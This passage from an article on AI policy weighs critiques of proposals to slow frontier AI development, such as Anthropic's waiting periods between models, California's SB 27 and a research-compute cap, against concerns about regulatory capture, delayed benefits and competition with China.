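The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that Anthropic will reach a model it can no longer stop after six more generations, and that research halts completely during each wait. The policy would then delay that model by six times 14 days, or 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the simulations support this, since research would continue during the waits. He compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car.

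Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors have to. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would dispute that he is on such a course. He also believes that a leading company can influence others to adopt safer practices, and that influence would weaken if the company fell behind. He says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that alone waited 90 days with each model could fall behind fairly soon.

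The AI Futures Project is more favourable to the idea but nearly as dissatisfied with the proposed lengths. Lifland calls 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique, but he would make even the 60 to 90 days longer. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. His group would rather stop AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If that view is right, a wait of weeks is not enough and can at most leave a little more time to agree on something stronger.

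### Too costly, or too convenient

Other critics think the rules would do harm, most obviously by delaying AI's benefits. Amodei himself wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. If that forecast is right, a four-month delay could mean that many people die who would otherwise have been cured. The delay is justified only if it reduces the risk enough, which depends on how people use the time.

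David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, usually by burdening smaller rivals. When Anthropic suggested earlier in the year that the world might need a way to slow AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

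The scope of the waiting period weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because SB 27 would bind only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Smaller firms could use any model they liked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bill, points out that this would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. He supports the bill, although he says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

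An agency that can extend one company's wait from 90 days to 180 has great power over which company gets ahead, and each company would have reason to lobby for a shorter wait for itself and longer ones for its competitors. A fixed period for everyone would limit both that power and the lobbying, but the agency couldn't adjust it in response to test results. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions on blocking models, and decisions to extend a wait would need one just as much.

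Opinion of SB 27 inside the companies is mixed. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill, based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support it. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports some of its provisions but worries about capping a share of computing.

### If China doesn't wait

The objection American politicians take most seriously is that China would keep going. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in the United States but not at all in China, it would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. A one-year delay from a compute cap could use up all of it.

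The loss would probably be smaller than that, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that if American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have weaker models to *distil* (use to train their own) and less valuable methods to steal. But under SB 27 a company could still sell its newest model straight away, so the waiting period would do little to stop distillation.

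In October, the research organisation Forethought published a fuller reply, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Parrack accepts the safety case for slower development and asks only whether it would put the US at too great a disadvantage. He argues that the country's lead of a few months in research is not its real advantage, because a rival can erase it overnight by stealing a model's weights. American companies are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state, and slower development would give them time to do so.

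Parrack says the United States' lasting advantage is that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could give up part of its lead and win it back later, or run far more AI workers than China even with models of the same quality. He adds that haste also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

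Parrack's ratios allow a rough test of the 15% cap. An American company with 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese company, using 15% of it for research, has about as much research computing as the Chinese company would if it used 52%. If the Chinese company used 64%, the share in Larsen and Dean's illustration, the American one would have about a fifth less. Such a cap could therefore remove most of the American advantage in research speed, though not the advantage in running AI workers. Parrack suggests a milder limit, with research computing at perhaps twice China's. A waiting period doesn't reduce the computing available for research, and it slows research most when the newest models are furthest ahead of their predecessors.

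Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. Either would weaken his case. Lifland answers the same objection with international agreement, because he wants a slowdown of many years and no American lead is that long.
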